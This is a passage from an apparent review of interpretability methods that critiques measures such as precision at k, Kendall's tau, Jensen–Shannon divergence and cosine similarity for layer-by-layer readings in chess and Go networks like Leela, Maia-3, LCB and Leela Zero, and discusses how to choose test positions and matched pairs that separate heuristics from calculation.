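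Magnitude precision also has limitations. When one move dominates the final policy, it measures little more than whether that move is on the layer's shortlist. It is even less informative when the final policy is flat, because if 32 moves all ended with the same probability, any shortlist would score 1. A long shortlist can also make a layer look closer to the final answer than it is. At layer 12 of 9JvtA, MP@2 is 0.16 but MP@5 is 0.85, because the winning knight check ranks fifth, with a probability of only 1.7%.

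Davis and Sukthankar found that P@1 varied widely between games at every layer of LCB, and that P@*k* varied less for larger *k*. They suggest that the network often identifies several plausible moves early, and that the best one typically emerges in the last three layers. That may be right, but some of the reduction in variation comes from averaging. For a single prediction, P@1 can only be 0 or 1, while P@5 averages over five places, so P@5 would vary less even if the layers did not tend to find good moves early.

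Lioubashevski and colleagues instead extend settling to lower places. Their *k*-th saturation layer is the earliest layer after which the token in *k*-th place never changes. This suits a language model, where the second and third most likely words may be good alternatives. It would give an odd result in 70v1B, where second place doesn't settle until the output. The pawn capture is still second at layer 13 but falls to about 23rd of 37 moves in the output, even though the move that replaces it leads it by only 0.17 percentage points.

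### Comparing whole rankings and policies

Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of moves. A pair is concordant if the layer and the final output put the two moves in the same order, and discordant if they disagree. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs among *n* moves,

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Kendall's *τ* runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. It is a problematic measure for chess because most legal moves are bad, and the order of bad moves hardly matters. The 37 legal moves in 70v1B form 666 pairs, and only 36 of them involve the queen capture. The other 630 compare moves that all end with probabilities between 0.21% and 0.45%. A layer that put the queen capture first and ordered the rest at random would have an expected *τ* of 36/666, or about 0.05, despite having the right answer.

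Sandmann and colleagues also computed *τ* using only moves that appear in the top five at some layer, and got nearly the same curve. This removes moves that were never candidates but keeps candidates the network later dropped. In 62FeU, for example, layer 9 ranks the queen check first, the knight check second and the rook move to h6 third. Layer 12 swaps the queen check and the rook move, leaving the knight check, which is the winning move, in second place. The final output gives the queen check 0.28% and the rook move 0.24%, and this difference makes *τ* for these three moves +1/3 at layer 9 and −1/3 at layer 12.

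The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares probabilities instead of ranks. For a layer's policy *p* and the final policy *q*, it takes their average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and computes

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also serves to train the tuned lens. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives its range as 0 to log 2, which becomes 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. The upper limit is useful because the plain Kullback–Leibler divergence can grow without bound when one policy gives a move almost nothing. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* uses the plain version on shortened lists of tokens and assigns 0.000000001 to any token missing from a list. The result then depends partly on that choice of floor. A chess policy covers only a few dozen legal moves, so there is no need to shorten it.

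In 70v1B the divergence is almost the same at layer 13 (0.21) as at layer 0 (0.22). About four fifths of the value at layer 13 comes from the pawn capture, which still has 36% of the probability there and almost none in the output. The divergence correctly reflects that the policy is about to change a lot, but it doesn't show that the top move will stay the same.

Turning a divergence into a settling layer requires a threshold. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the first layer where the divergence from the final output falls below a fixed threshold, and *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture. For 70v1B, a threshold of 0.3 gives layer 0 and a threshold of 0.1 gives layer 2. If the divergence must also stay below the threshold in every later layer, the settling layers become 8 and 14, respectively. The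 same puzzle and measure therefore give four different settling layers, spread over the entire network. A finding that some positions settle earlier than others is unreliable unless it holds for several thresholds and for both rules.

*Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares each layer with the next rather than with the final one, and finds large differences up to about layer 18 and almost none afterwards. This comparison shows where the policy changes, which is informative if the changes are sudden. But a series of small differences doesn't prove that the network has finished. In 70v1B the divergence is only about 0.04 between layers 12 and 13, but 0.21 between layer 13 and the output.

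### Angles, entropy and logits

Cosine similarity treats the scores at a layer as a vector *u* and the final scores as a vector *v*, and measures the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Davis and Sukthankar use cosine similarity on LCB's raw logits as a sign of how much computation remains. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the logits, so a layer that only slightly prefers one move can match perfectly with one that strongly prefers it. A more serious weakness is that adding a constant to every logit changes the cosine but not the policy, since softmax depends only on differences. Suppose a layer gives three moves logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the final output gives them 0, 1 and 2. The cosine is 0.2, but adding 10 to every logit raises it to 0.99. Subtracting each vector's mean first gives −1, which is the sensible value for two opposite rankings. Even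 then, a language model may have a high cosine simply because it gives low scores to the many squares that no piece can reach.

Entropy doesn't measure how close a layer's output is to the final output, and it can't show which move leads. In 70v1B it falls only from about 1.4 bits at layer 7 to 1.3 bits at layer 8, although the leading move changes from the pawn capture back to the queen capture. Entropy also depends heavily on unlikely moves. The final policy gives the queen capture 89% probability but still has an entropy of about 1.1 bits, and about 0.9 of those bits come from the 36 moves that share the remaining probability.

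Litman measures the support for one chosen move, independently of its rank. With *z*<sub>k</sub> for the move's logit at reading point *k*,

commitment point = smallest *k* with *z*<sub>k</sub> greater than 0.75 × the move's final logit

Litman prefers logits because a move's rank also depends on the other moves, so its rank may change for reasons unrelated to the computation of interest. In 62FeU, for example, the knight check barely changes between layers 8 and 9, from 20% to 19%, but it falls from first to second because the queen check rises from 15% to 49%. The fraction is high because the early readings are uncertain while the network is still processing the position.

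The drawback is again that the measure depends on the logits' zero point. If a move's logit is 5 at some layer and 8 at the end, it has reached 63% of its final value and does not count as committed. Adding 10 to every logit raises the ratio to 15/18, or 83%, without changing any probability. The rule also makes sense only when the final logit is positive. The zero point may be stable enough for comparisons within one network, but comparing commitment points between networks would be risky. Litman uses the measure only to check results from ablation. Using the difference between the move's logit and its best rival's would remove the effect of added constants, but the measure would then depend on the rivals again.

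A move's probability can rise across the layers and still be far too low for the move to be chosen. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) gave 20 chess puzzles to language models and tracked the log-probability of the correct move. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average rose from −47.59 at the first layer to −21.46 at the last. If these are natural logarithms, the final figure corresponds to a probability of about one in two billion, and the correct move was often not the top candidate. A plot of the rise alone would make it look as though the network was steadily finding the answer.

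### What chance and simple rules would give

Whether layer 6 is early for a move to appear depends on how often the move would appear there by chance, which depends mostly on the number of options. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks four answer options at each layer of a language model, so a random ranking would put the final answer first 25% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a random ranking of 38 legal moves. For precision at *k*, the chance level is *k* divided by the number of legal moves. For the top five moves, that is 0.13 when there are 38 legal moves and 1 when there are only five.

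The chance that a move ranks near the top at least once by luck grows with the number of layers. If layers 0 to 13 each ranked 38 moves at random, a given move would lead at least once in 31% of positions, reach the top two at least once in 53%, and reach the top five at least once in 86%. Settling by luck is much less likely. To settle by layer 12, the move would have to lead at both layer 12 and layer 13, which would happen once in 1,444 positions. But these figures assume that the layers are independent, and real layers mostly build on what they receive. A move that leads by accident at layer 10 has a good chance of still leading at layer 11, so some apparent settling is only an accidental lead that persists.

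An untrained network can show how much of a pattern comes from effects such as persistence. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the top candidate for the next token tends to stop changing before the second, the second before the third, and so on. They propose that the network determines one token and then moves on to the next. A simple classifier identified from the network's vectors which place in the ranking it was supposedly working on, with 91% accuracy against a chance level of 20%. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 XL with random weights, the top four candidates still tended to settle in order, and the classifier reached 86% against a chance level of 33%.

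They conclude that the order is built into the architecture. But a random network has no answer to decide on, so the order alone isn't evidence of decisions. A plausible reason for the order is that the highest scores in a random list are usually further apart than those in the middle. Small additions by later layers would then keep reshuffling the lower places after the top one had stopped changing.

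Lioubashevski and colleagues also tested their proposal by intervention. They took vectors from one run at the layer where its top token had settled, and inserted them into another run that had the same final prediction but normally settled much later. The second run then often settled at once, which almost never happened with vectors from before the settling layer. This supports the measure by showing that settling corresponds to something in the vectors. But the inserted vectors already ranked the shared prediction first, so the result might again reflect persistence rather than a signal to move on.

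For chess, a baseline should also include beginners' rules of thumb, such as preferring captures or checks. This is easy to work out from the tables for the three puzzles.

| Puzzle | Legal moves | Captures | Checks | Chance that a random capture wins | Chance that a random check wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70v1B | 37 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 62FeU | 38 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 9JvtA | 32 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 33% |

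The two moves that hold the top places in 70v1B from layer 0 to layer 13 are the only two captures on the board, and the queen capture is also the only check. A rule that ranked captures first and broke ties in favour of checks would have produced the right answer at layer 0 without considering any later moves. The early lead is therefore not evidence of anything deeper than this rule, even though it looks impressive against the 2.7% baseline for a random legal move.

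62FeU is more informative. The captures that lead through layer 5 all lose to a move that isn't a capture, which a preference for captures can't explain. The only two checks each lead at some point between layers 6 and 11, so a simple preference for checks could explain much of what happens in those layers. But it can't explain the rook move at layer 12, which is neither a capture nor a check, or why the knight check finally beats the queen check by 88% to 0.3%.

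### Averages and the positions they leave out

Between layers 12 and 13, the average probability of the winning move in the three puzzles rises from 35% to 42%, but the change in each puzzle is much larger. The probability rises by 21 percentage points in 62FeU and 23 in 9JvtA, and falls by 22 in 70v1B.

Sandmann and colleagues plot medians with bands that contain the middle 50 and 90% of positions, which shows how much the positions differ at each layer. But the bands don't show how each position's value changes from one layer to the next. Positions whose values make large jumps in opposite directions can produce the same bands as positions whose values never change. To reveal sudden jumps, a researcher can plot individual positions or count how many positions have a new top move at each layer.

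A histogram of first appearances is also better than a mean. *Darkness Visible* uses the tuned lens and reports that 9.7% of the correct tokens first rank top at the input or after the first layer, only 5.3% over the next four layers, and 31.9% over the last seven. The mean falls between the sixth and seventh layers, which describes neither the early group nor the late one well. A mean would also hide how many correct tokens rank top at some point. About 47% do, but only 39% rank top at the final output, so about 8% reach the top rank and then lose it.

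The remaining 53% never rank top, so it is unclear how to include them in a mean. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) computes first appearance only for images whose correct class leads at some layer. This is reasonable, but if training changes which images qualify, the average can shift even when the correct class appears at the same layer in every image that qualifies both before and after training. Lioubashevski and colleagues leave out tokens whose top prediction settles in the last 15% of layers, because they want to study what happens after settling. Applied to Leela, their rule would keep 70v1B and discard 62FeU and 9JvtA, the two puzzles whose answers arrive late.

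## Choosing test positions that separate heuristics from calculation

A simple preference for captures and checks is enough to solve puzzle 70v1B. A network that calculates would pick the same move, so a researcher can't tell from this position which method the network used, even by carefully tracking the move through the layers. In a useful test position, the rule of thumb and the calculation lead to different moves, or a small change to the board would change the move chosen by only one of them.

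Researchers can take positions from several sources, and each leaves a different simple explanation open.

| Positions | What they can show | Simple explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with one winning line | Whether and when the correct move appears | A habit of capturing or giving check |
| Puzzles that a strong network solves and a weak one fails | How the strong network handles hard positions | A larger stock of patterns |
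| Positions from ordinary games | What the network usually does | Several moves may be equally good |
| Standard openings | When a familiar move appears | Memory |
| Go ladders, in which one side chases a group of stones across the board | Whether a distant stone affects a local move | A search for stones along one line |

### Why researchers use forcing puzzles

A puzzle has one correct move, and a chess engine can check the line that follows it.

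Researchers have to know which future move to look for inside a network, and a forced reply from the opponent narrows the options. If the opponent had 30 reasonable replies, there could be 30 different third moves, and a network that looks ahead might represent any of them. In the knight sacrifice on g6 from Jenner and colleagues, the opponent's reply is forced, so the rook's move to h4 is the only third move worth looking for.

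Forcing puzzles test only a simple kind of calculation, because the network can follow a single line without comparing alternatives. Cruz therefore assembled 609 puzzles with two good lines for *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In each puzzle, Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of about one half. These puzzles can show whether the squares of one line affect the choice of the other.

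Long lines are also scarce. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists about 6.35 million puzzles by length. About half take two moves by the solver, or three counting both sides. Only 8% take four or more moves by the solver, and 15% take one, which leaves no third move to look for. Cruz had about 22,000 puzzles for studying lines of three and five moves but only 2,200 for lines of seven.

### What puzzles favour

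About 31% of the Lichess puzzles end in checkmate. The final move is always a check, and the moves before it often are too. A network that simply ranked checks first would solve many of these puzzles and appear to have calculated the mate. If its early layers favoured checks in general, this would also distort timing, because the winning move would appear early in many puzzles for reasons unrelated to the line that follows.

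Puzzles, by contrast, make cautious rules less reliable. In ordinary play, giving pieces away is usually a mistake. But in the 10,000 puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used, the winning line gives up material at some point in 26% of the puzzles Leela solves and 57% of the forgotten ones. They call puzzles "adversarial by construction" for this reason. When they altered Leela's vectors at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less, it solved 92.4% of the puzzles, up from 88.6%. The altered network wouldn't necessarily win more games, because bold play doesn't help in this way in most positions.

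One remedy is to add positions in which the tempting check fails and a quiet move wins. Suppose every position in a set has exactly one legal check, and the check wins in 80% of them. A network that always gives check would score 80%. If the set were balanced so that checks won in half the positions and quiet moves in the other half, it would score 50%. Scoring the halves separately would reveal the heuristic, because the network would get 100% where checks win and 0% where quiet moves win. A network that calculates should do reasonably well on both halves.

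However, a quiet move leaves the opponent many replies, so the researcher no longer knows which third move to look for. Quiet positions are therefore better for exposing a preference for checks than for finding look-ahead inside the network.

### Puzzles that a weak network fails

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough. They took 900,000 Lichess puzzles with lines of at least three moves and compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met these conditions:

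- Little Demon 2 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by how people do on it, but Jenner and colleagues preferred to judge difficulty with a weak network, because puzzles that are hard for people may not be hard for a network.

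The filter strengthened the bias towards sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues report weaker signs of look-ahead in the remaining 17%.

Cruz turned this difference into a labelling system. Each digit stands for the square where a move lands, so a repeated digit means a repeated square. The knight sacrifice on g6 belongs to set 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares belongs to set 123. An added letter separates checkmates from other wins. The attention head that matters most in set 112 matters much less in the other three-move sets, so a result from a mixed collection of puzzles may mostly describe its largest set.

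A puzzle that a weak network fails also may not require calculation. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, so it may just have stored more patterns. A wide network with very few layers might be a better filter. It could store many patterns but carry out few steps of calculation, so the puzzles it failed would be more likely to need several.

The filtered set also cannot show how often Leela calculates, because Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead seemed likely. They make no claim about other positions. Estimating how often Leela calculates would require positions sampled from ordinary games.

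### Ordinary games, openings and unfamiliar boards

Ordinary positions often have several good moves, which makes measures of timing less reliable. If two moves are equally strong, the network's preference may switch between them until the last layer, so its answer settles late even though there was nothing left to calculate. A researcher can reduce this problem by using an engine's evaluations to keep only positions where the best move is clearly better than the next. Like puzzles, these positions have one clearly best move, but they are not selected for sacrifices.

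A strong move in the opening may come from memory. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) points out that the extensive theory of standard openings encourages reliance on memorized sequences. An answer that forms in early layers on a well-known opening position is therefore weak evidence about how a network handles new problems, but it can serve as a baseline for how soon recalled moves appear in that network.

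*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* uses Chess960 to reduce the role of memory. This variant keeps the rules of movement and the aim of the game but shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank, which gives 959 starting positions besides the standard one. If the network's choice of opening moves settled in much later layers in Chess960 than in standard chess, memory would be a plausible reason for the difference.

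Unfamiliar positions can also differ from familiar ones in other ways. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares language models on familiar boards and on boards with randomly placed pieces. The player to move is in check on 54% of the random boards but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, 57 to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards occur when the player is in check. Much of the apparent failure to generalize is therefore a failure to deal with check. But even when the player is not in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rises from 33% in slightly unfamiliar positions to 52% in random ones.

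Checks would also complicate layer-by-layer readings, because a player in check often has only a few legal moves, which makes any given move more likely to rank first by luck. Random boards could then produce early answers even if the network evaluated them poorly.

### Building matched pairs

Comparing a matched pair of almost identical boards avoids many of these problems. The researcher leaves the area around the first move unchanged and changes a piece elsewhere so that the tactic fails. One example is the black knight added on g2 to guard h4 in the g6 sacrifice.

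Jenner and colleagues automated the search for such changes:

1. Generate a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square, and discard any illegal positions.
2. Keep the boards on which Leela gives the original best move less than 10%.
3. Discard boards on which Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by more than 0.2.
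4. Discard boards on which the player is much better off than before, since these usually offer a new and stronger move.
5. From the remaining boards, take the one on which Little Demon 2's policy changes least, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Little Demon 2 gave the correct move a probability of at most 10% before the change, so the largest drop that step 3 allows is from 10% to about 8.3%. The change therefore barely affects the weak network's probability for the move but makes Leela stop choosing it. Changes that spoil the move in an obvious way, such as a pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands, usually fail this step.

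This procedure relies on Leela's own evaluation to establish that the move has become bad. That is enough for activation patching, which needs two boards with different outputs, but not for testing whether Leela is right, because the selection removes every board on which the tactic fails and Leela plays it anyway. A heuristic would be easiest to detect on those boards. To test whether Leela is right, researchers should use an engine such as Stockfish to determine whether the tactic still works, and keep the pair whatever Leela plays.

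Adding a black knight on g2 guards h4, but it also gives Black extra material, which could by itself lower the probability of a sacrifice. A third board controls for this by placing the knight on a square where it neither guards h4 nor otherwise interferes with the attack. If the probability falls only when the knight is on g2, the extra material isn't the cause.

Pairs also measure timing better than a single position. Suppose the sacrifice ranks first on both boards through layer 9, and its probability drops on the altered board from layer 10 on. The early lead must then come from features the two boards share, and the guard on h4 shows up in the readings only later. The settling layer on the original board might be 2, which alone would suggest that nothing important happened after layer 2.

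Maia-3 even allows pairs with no change to the board, because its input includes the players' ratings. Litman gives the formula for the vector that represents a rating *k*:

*e*<sub>k</sub> = *γ* *e*<sub>weak</sub> + (1 − *γ*) *e*<sub>strong</sub>, where *γ* = (5000 − *k*)/5000

The network learns two vectors, *e*<sub>weak</sub> and *e*<sub>strong</sub>, in training. A rating of 1200 mixes them 76 to 24, and a rating of 2700 mixes them 46 to 54. If a move appears at different layers when the same position is run at both ratings, the difference comes from the rating. The final move may also differ, because Maia-3 predicts what players of each strength would choose.

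### Ladders in Go

In the board game Go, a distant stone can decide whether a group is captured. Players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, each attacking move leaves the group with one free point. The defender extends the group to gain another, and the attacker takes that away too. The chase runs diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and the attacker captures it. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

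A player can read a ladder one step at a time because every reply is forced. The start of the ladder looks the same with or without a breaker, so the two boards form a matched pair. In 2023, researchers built 50 such pairs for Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with 40 layers that is separate from Leela Chess Zero. On average, the network assigned the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% when the ladder worked and 3% when there was a breaker.

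Leela Zero's design also limits how early a distant stone can affect its choice of move. Leela Zero is a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information at most two points in any direction. In one test position, the breaker was so far away that it could not affect the ladder move in fewer than four layers. Chess transformers have no comparable limit, because attention can connect any two squares in a single layer.

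The researchers traced most of the difference between the boards to one channel, one of the 256 numbers that Leela Zero keeps for each point. Copying this channel's values in layers 0 to 4 from the board with a breaker to the board without one produced 80% of the change in the move's log-probability. The network had therefore detected the breaker within the first five of its 40 layers, almost as soon as the information could arrive.

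By timing alone, this would count as a heuristic, even though people read ladders out move by move. A further control gives some support to that classification. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel's values stayed nearly the same. The channel seems to respond to a stone in a certain direction, whether or not there is a ladder for the stone to break.

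The network could judge the simplest ladders by looking along a diagonal for a stone, without representing any of the moves in between. The test would need harder positions to separate this shortcut from calculation, such as ones where a stone in the path doesn't save the group, or where stones beside the path do. These positions would have to stay fairly close to normal play. Leela Zero judged ladders less well when they began with an unusually long chain of stones, probably because players rarely play ladders out and so few such positions appeared in its training data.

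### Knight forks in Maia-3

David Litman's 2026 study of knight forks, a series of forum posts that were not peer reviewed, shows how control positions can overturn a convincing result. Litman used the smallest Maia-3 network, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and set it to imitate highly rated players.

A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. Litman collected 500 positions with knight forks from Lichess games. In each one, the knight gives check and attacks the queen, captures nothing as it lands, and is safe from immediate capture. The opponent has to respond to the check, so they usually lose the queen. Using the logit lens, Litman found that the fork's logit first exceeded 2.5 at the attention sublayer of layer 5 in about 92% of the positions.

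To test whether any strong move becomes readable at layer 5, Litman took the same measurement for the second-best move in each position. Only 18% of these moves crossed the threshold there. The comparison is imperfect because second-best moves tend to have lower logits, and a move that never reaches 2.5 can't cross it at layer 5. The result therefore depends on the strength of the move as well as on timing.

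Litman then kept the knight move but removed one or both of its targets, deleting the queen and relocating the king. The table gives the share of positions in which the move's logit first crossed the threshold at layer 5's attention sublayer.

| | Queen attacked | No queen to attack |
|---|---|---|
| King in check | 92% | 70% |
| King relocated | 32% | 6% |

Most of the effect comes from the check. Compared with a knight move that has neither target, a check adds 64 percentage points and an attack on the queen adds 26. Adding these to the 6% for a move with neither target gives 96%, close to the 92% for real forks. Litman did the same sum with logits at every reading point, and it almost matched the logits for real forks until the final layer, where they were about 1.5 higher than the sum predicted. For most of its depth, Maia-3 therefore seems to add support for a check to support for an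 attack on the queen, rather than detect the fork as a separate pattern.

Deleting the queen can also leave a winning move in place. In Litman's main example, the fork is also checkmate, so the knight move wins with or without the queen. After the queen was deleted, the knight check remained Maia-3's top choice in 34% of the 500 positions. A general preference for checks could also explain this. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that an earlier Maia network suggested captures and checks more often than Leela did. The authors relate this to a known human bias towards aggressive moves.

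Litman next removed the output of one attention head at a time in layer 5. Without head 5, the fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, which would cut its odds against any given rival about nineteenfold if the rival's logit stayed the same. Removing any other head changed the fork's logit by at most 0.14. The fork lost first place in 62 of 100 positions without head 5, and in at most 11 without any other head. The large causal effect of this one head seemed to confirm that the network had a fork detector.

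But the best move in all of these positions was a knight move. Attention in Maia-3 has a part that depends on what is on the squares and a geometric part, which Monroe and colleagues designed to capture relations such as two squares being a rook's move apart. In head 5, the geometric part closely resembles the pattern of a knight's moves. Litman therefore repeated the ablation on other kinds of moves. In the next table, a negative number means the head had supported the move, and a positive number means it had suppressed the move.

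| Move | Average change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that creates a threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

Ablating the head had almost no effect on pawn forks, although they attack the same two pieces, but it did affect knight moves that were not forks. Litman concluded that the head grades knight moves in general, supporting those that create real threats and suppressing pointless ones. The original ablation result was correct, but it could only show that the head mattered in those positions. Working out what the head responds to required testing forks by a different piece and knight moves that were not forks.

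The new description has a weakness too, because part of the pattern follows from how Litman selected the moves. A move counts as "good" if it is Maia-3's top choice, and as "bad" if Maia-3 ranks it low and gives it a probability of at most 2%. Any head that influences the output will tend to support the moves that end up on top and oppose those that end up at the bottom. Judging the moves with a separate engine would avoid this problem. The differences between quiet and threatening moves within each group are harder to explain by how the moves were selected.

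Layer 5 is the sixth of eight layers, so the forks become readable fairly late. That timing would suggest calculation, but a head that scores knight moves by their threats sounds more like a rule of thumb. The study can't distinguish the two because it doesn't test whether Maia-3 represents the capture of the queen on the following move, and it has no matched positions in which the fork fails. Adding a distant bishop that could take the knight on its landing square would create such positions, since the knight would still give check and attack the queen but the fork would fail. Litman excluded forks of this kind when collecting the positions.

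## What layer-by-layer readings show in game-playing networks

The knight forks in Maia-3 mostly became readable at the same layer, but they were selected to be alike. Studies of more varied positions seem to disagree about when a network's choice forms. In the chess language model LCB, much of the computation appears complete by layer 9 of 12. In Leela, the move ranking barely resembles the final one until the last three of 15 layers. The researchers used different measures, which explains part of the disagreement. The networks and test positions also differ in several ways, and nobody has yet tested how most of these affect the results.

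### An early shortlist in LCB

Davis and Sukthankar ran LCB on the first 20 tokens of 1,000 Lichess games. A move takes two tokens, so this covered ten moves per game, five by each player. At each token, they compared the reading from every layer with the final prediction.

Before layer 1, the reading's cosine similarity to the output is near zero. The vector there mostly reflects the token the network has just received. In one example, the network has received c1, where a bishop stands, and has to predict where the bishop will go. The first reading points to c1 itself. By layer 2, e3, the square the network finally chooses, already stands out. Over all the games, the median similarity reaches 92% by layer 9, and Davis and Sukthankar conclude that much of the computation is complete by then.

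Davis and Sukthankar also found that 37 of LCB's 144 attention heads follow one of four regular patterns, such as attending only to the squares where earlier moves started. Of these heads, 32 are in the first seven layers, and they conclude that these layers contribute most to the choice of move. This conclusion is weaker than the first, because they did not remove any heads to see whether the predictions changed. Heads with regular patterns are also the easiest to recognise. Some heads in layer 12 spread their attention widely and probably respond to the particular position, and these could matter just as much.

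The best move typically becomes the top-ranked square only in the last three layers, so the study supports both an early shortlist and a late choice. Davis and Sukthankar do not settle what the last five layers do.

### Three phases in Leela

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the policies read from Leela's layers get stronger in three phases. They later doubled the number of games in the tournament between these policies to 400 per pair, and no rating changed by more than 61 points. The table gives the later ratings, first for top moves and then for sampled moves. The last column gives ratings from rapid games against other bots on Lichess.

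| Layer | Top move | Sampled moves | Lichess rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 46 | 492 |
| 0 | 609 | 387 | 617 |
| 1 | 655 | 391 | 569 |
| 2 | 730 | 469 | 669 |
| 3 | 832 | 585 | 789 |
| 4 | 908 | 718 | 791 |
| 5 | 993 | 810 | 871 |
| 6 | 997 | 799 | 907 |
| 7 | 1028 | 816 | 954 |
| 8 | 1030 | 813 | 954 |
| 9 | 1055 | 851 | 985 |
| 10 | 1082 | 872 | 1008 |
| 11 | 1117 | 876 | 1072 |
| 12 | 1356 | 1065 | 1324 |
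| 13 | 1670 | 1119 | 1637 |
| 14 (output) | 2268 | 1367 | 2237 |

When each layer's policy plays its top move, layers 0 to 5 add about 107 rating points each, layers 6 to 11 add only about 21 each, and the last three add about 384 each. The output is rated so far above layer 13 that it should score about 97% in a match against it.

The margins of error in the middle of the table are about 10 points, so the order of neighbouring layers there is uncertain. Layers 5 and 6 swap ranks when the policies sample their moves. The Lichess ratings have a margin of 45 points, and the weakest bots repeatedly played the same few opponents. But all three columns show the plateau and the steep rise after layer 11, so the phases aren't specific to one way of playing the games.

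The last layers could add hundreds of Elo points by correcting bad moves in a small share of positions, because a single blunder can lose a game. A policy that avoids losing blunders on 98% of its moves gets through 40 moves without one in about 45% of games. At 99%, it does so in about 67% of games.

Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's policy with the final policy on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Kendall's rank correlation between the two stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. It is negative in the earliest layers, so moves that rank high there tend to end up low. An early preference for captures may be part of the reason. In puzzle 62FeU, the captures that dominate after layer 0 together get less than 2% of the probability in the final policy.

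The median Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final policy also stays high until the last layers. Since the median entropy barely changes, the early policies differ from the final one mainly in which moves they favour.

In the median position, Leela's final move has almost no probability in the first layers. Yet at every layer, the network gives that move a probability of 60% or more in at least one position in twenty. Sandmann and colleagues describe these positions as having already converged. The actual share of converged positions could be smaller, since the move may lose its lead in a later layer, or larger, since a move can lead with less than 60%. It would also help to know whether these are positions that leave little to decide, such as recaptures or positions with only two or three legal moves.

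The early and middle layers do reasonably well on easy puzzles, and the last layers bring the largest gains on hard ones. New solutions appear mostly in the first and last layers. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the middle layers build features that the last layers use to choose a move. Two other observations fit this idea. The feed-forward sublayer's output becomes much larger in the last layer, and Jenner and colleagues found a head in layer 12 that carries information about later moves to the squares of the first move.

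However, the readings would also show a plateau if the middle layers contributed very little. Removing these layers one at a time and measuring the loss in playing strength would help settle the question.

### Early candidates in a Go network

In the Go network Leela Zero, the leading moves seem to emerge early and the full policy late. The 2023 study that tested the network on ladders also applied its policy head after each of its 40 layers. On two example boards, the moves with the highest final probabilities already stood out at layer 10, but the readings remained noisy and didn't closely resemble the full final policy until after layer 30. The researchers also tracked the overall trend by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 50 boards from real games.

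Leela Zero, like Leela, learned to match the results of a search, so training on search results doesn't by itself rule out candidate moves appearing early. This evidence comes from only two boards, and a move that stands out in a picture may not rank first. Still, the example shows that the same readings can suggest an answer forms early or late, depending on whether one examines the leading moves or the whole policy.

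### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | LCB | Leela | Leela Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to match | Moves people played | Results of a search | Results of a search |
| Test positions | First ten moves of 1,000 games | 10,000 positions from engine games | 50 boards from real games |
| One reading predicts | A square | A whole move | A whole move |
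| Main comparison with the output | Cosine similarity of logits | Rank correlation and divergence | Divergence |
| Close to the output | By layer 9 of 12 | In the last three of 15 layers | After layer 30 of 40 |

The choice of measure matters because cosine similarity can be high before the plausible squares are in their final order. LCB's vocabulary has 77 tokens, most of which are impossible at any given point. Suppose that ten squares are plausible, with logits averaging 5, and that the other 67 tokens all have a logit of −5. Suppose also that the plausible squares differ from their average by about 1, in an order unrelated to the final one. The cosine similarity with the output would still be about 0.99, and subtracting the mean from each set of logits would hardly change it. A median of 92% at layer 9 could therefore mean that the logits at that layer separate the plausible squares from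 the other tokens but do not yet rank those squares as the output does. This fits the same study's finding that the best move emerges late.

Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it counts hopeless moves. But Leela's curve barely changed when Sandmann and colleagues left those moves out, so the late change in Leela's rankings is not just a reordering of bad moves. A fair comparison would apply every measure to both networks, which would need no new training.

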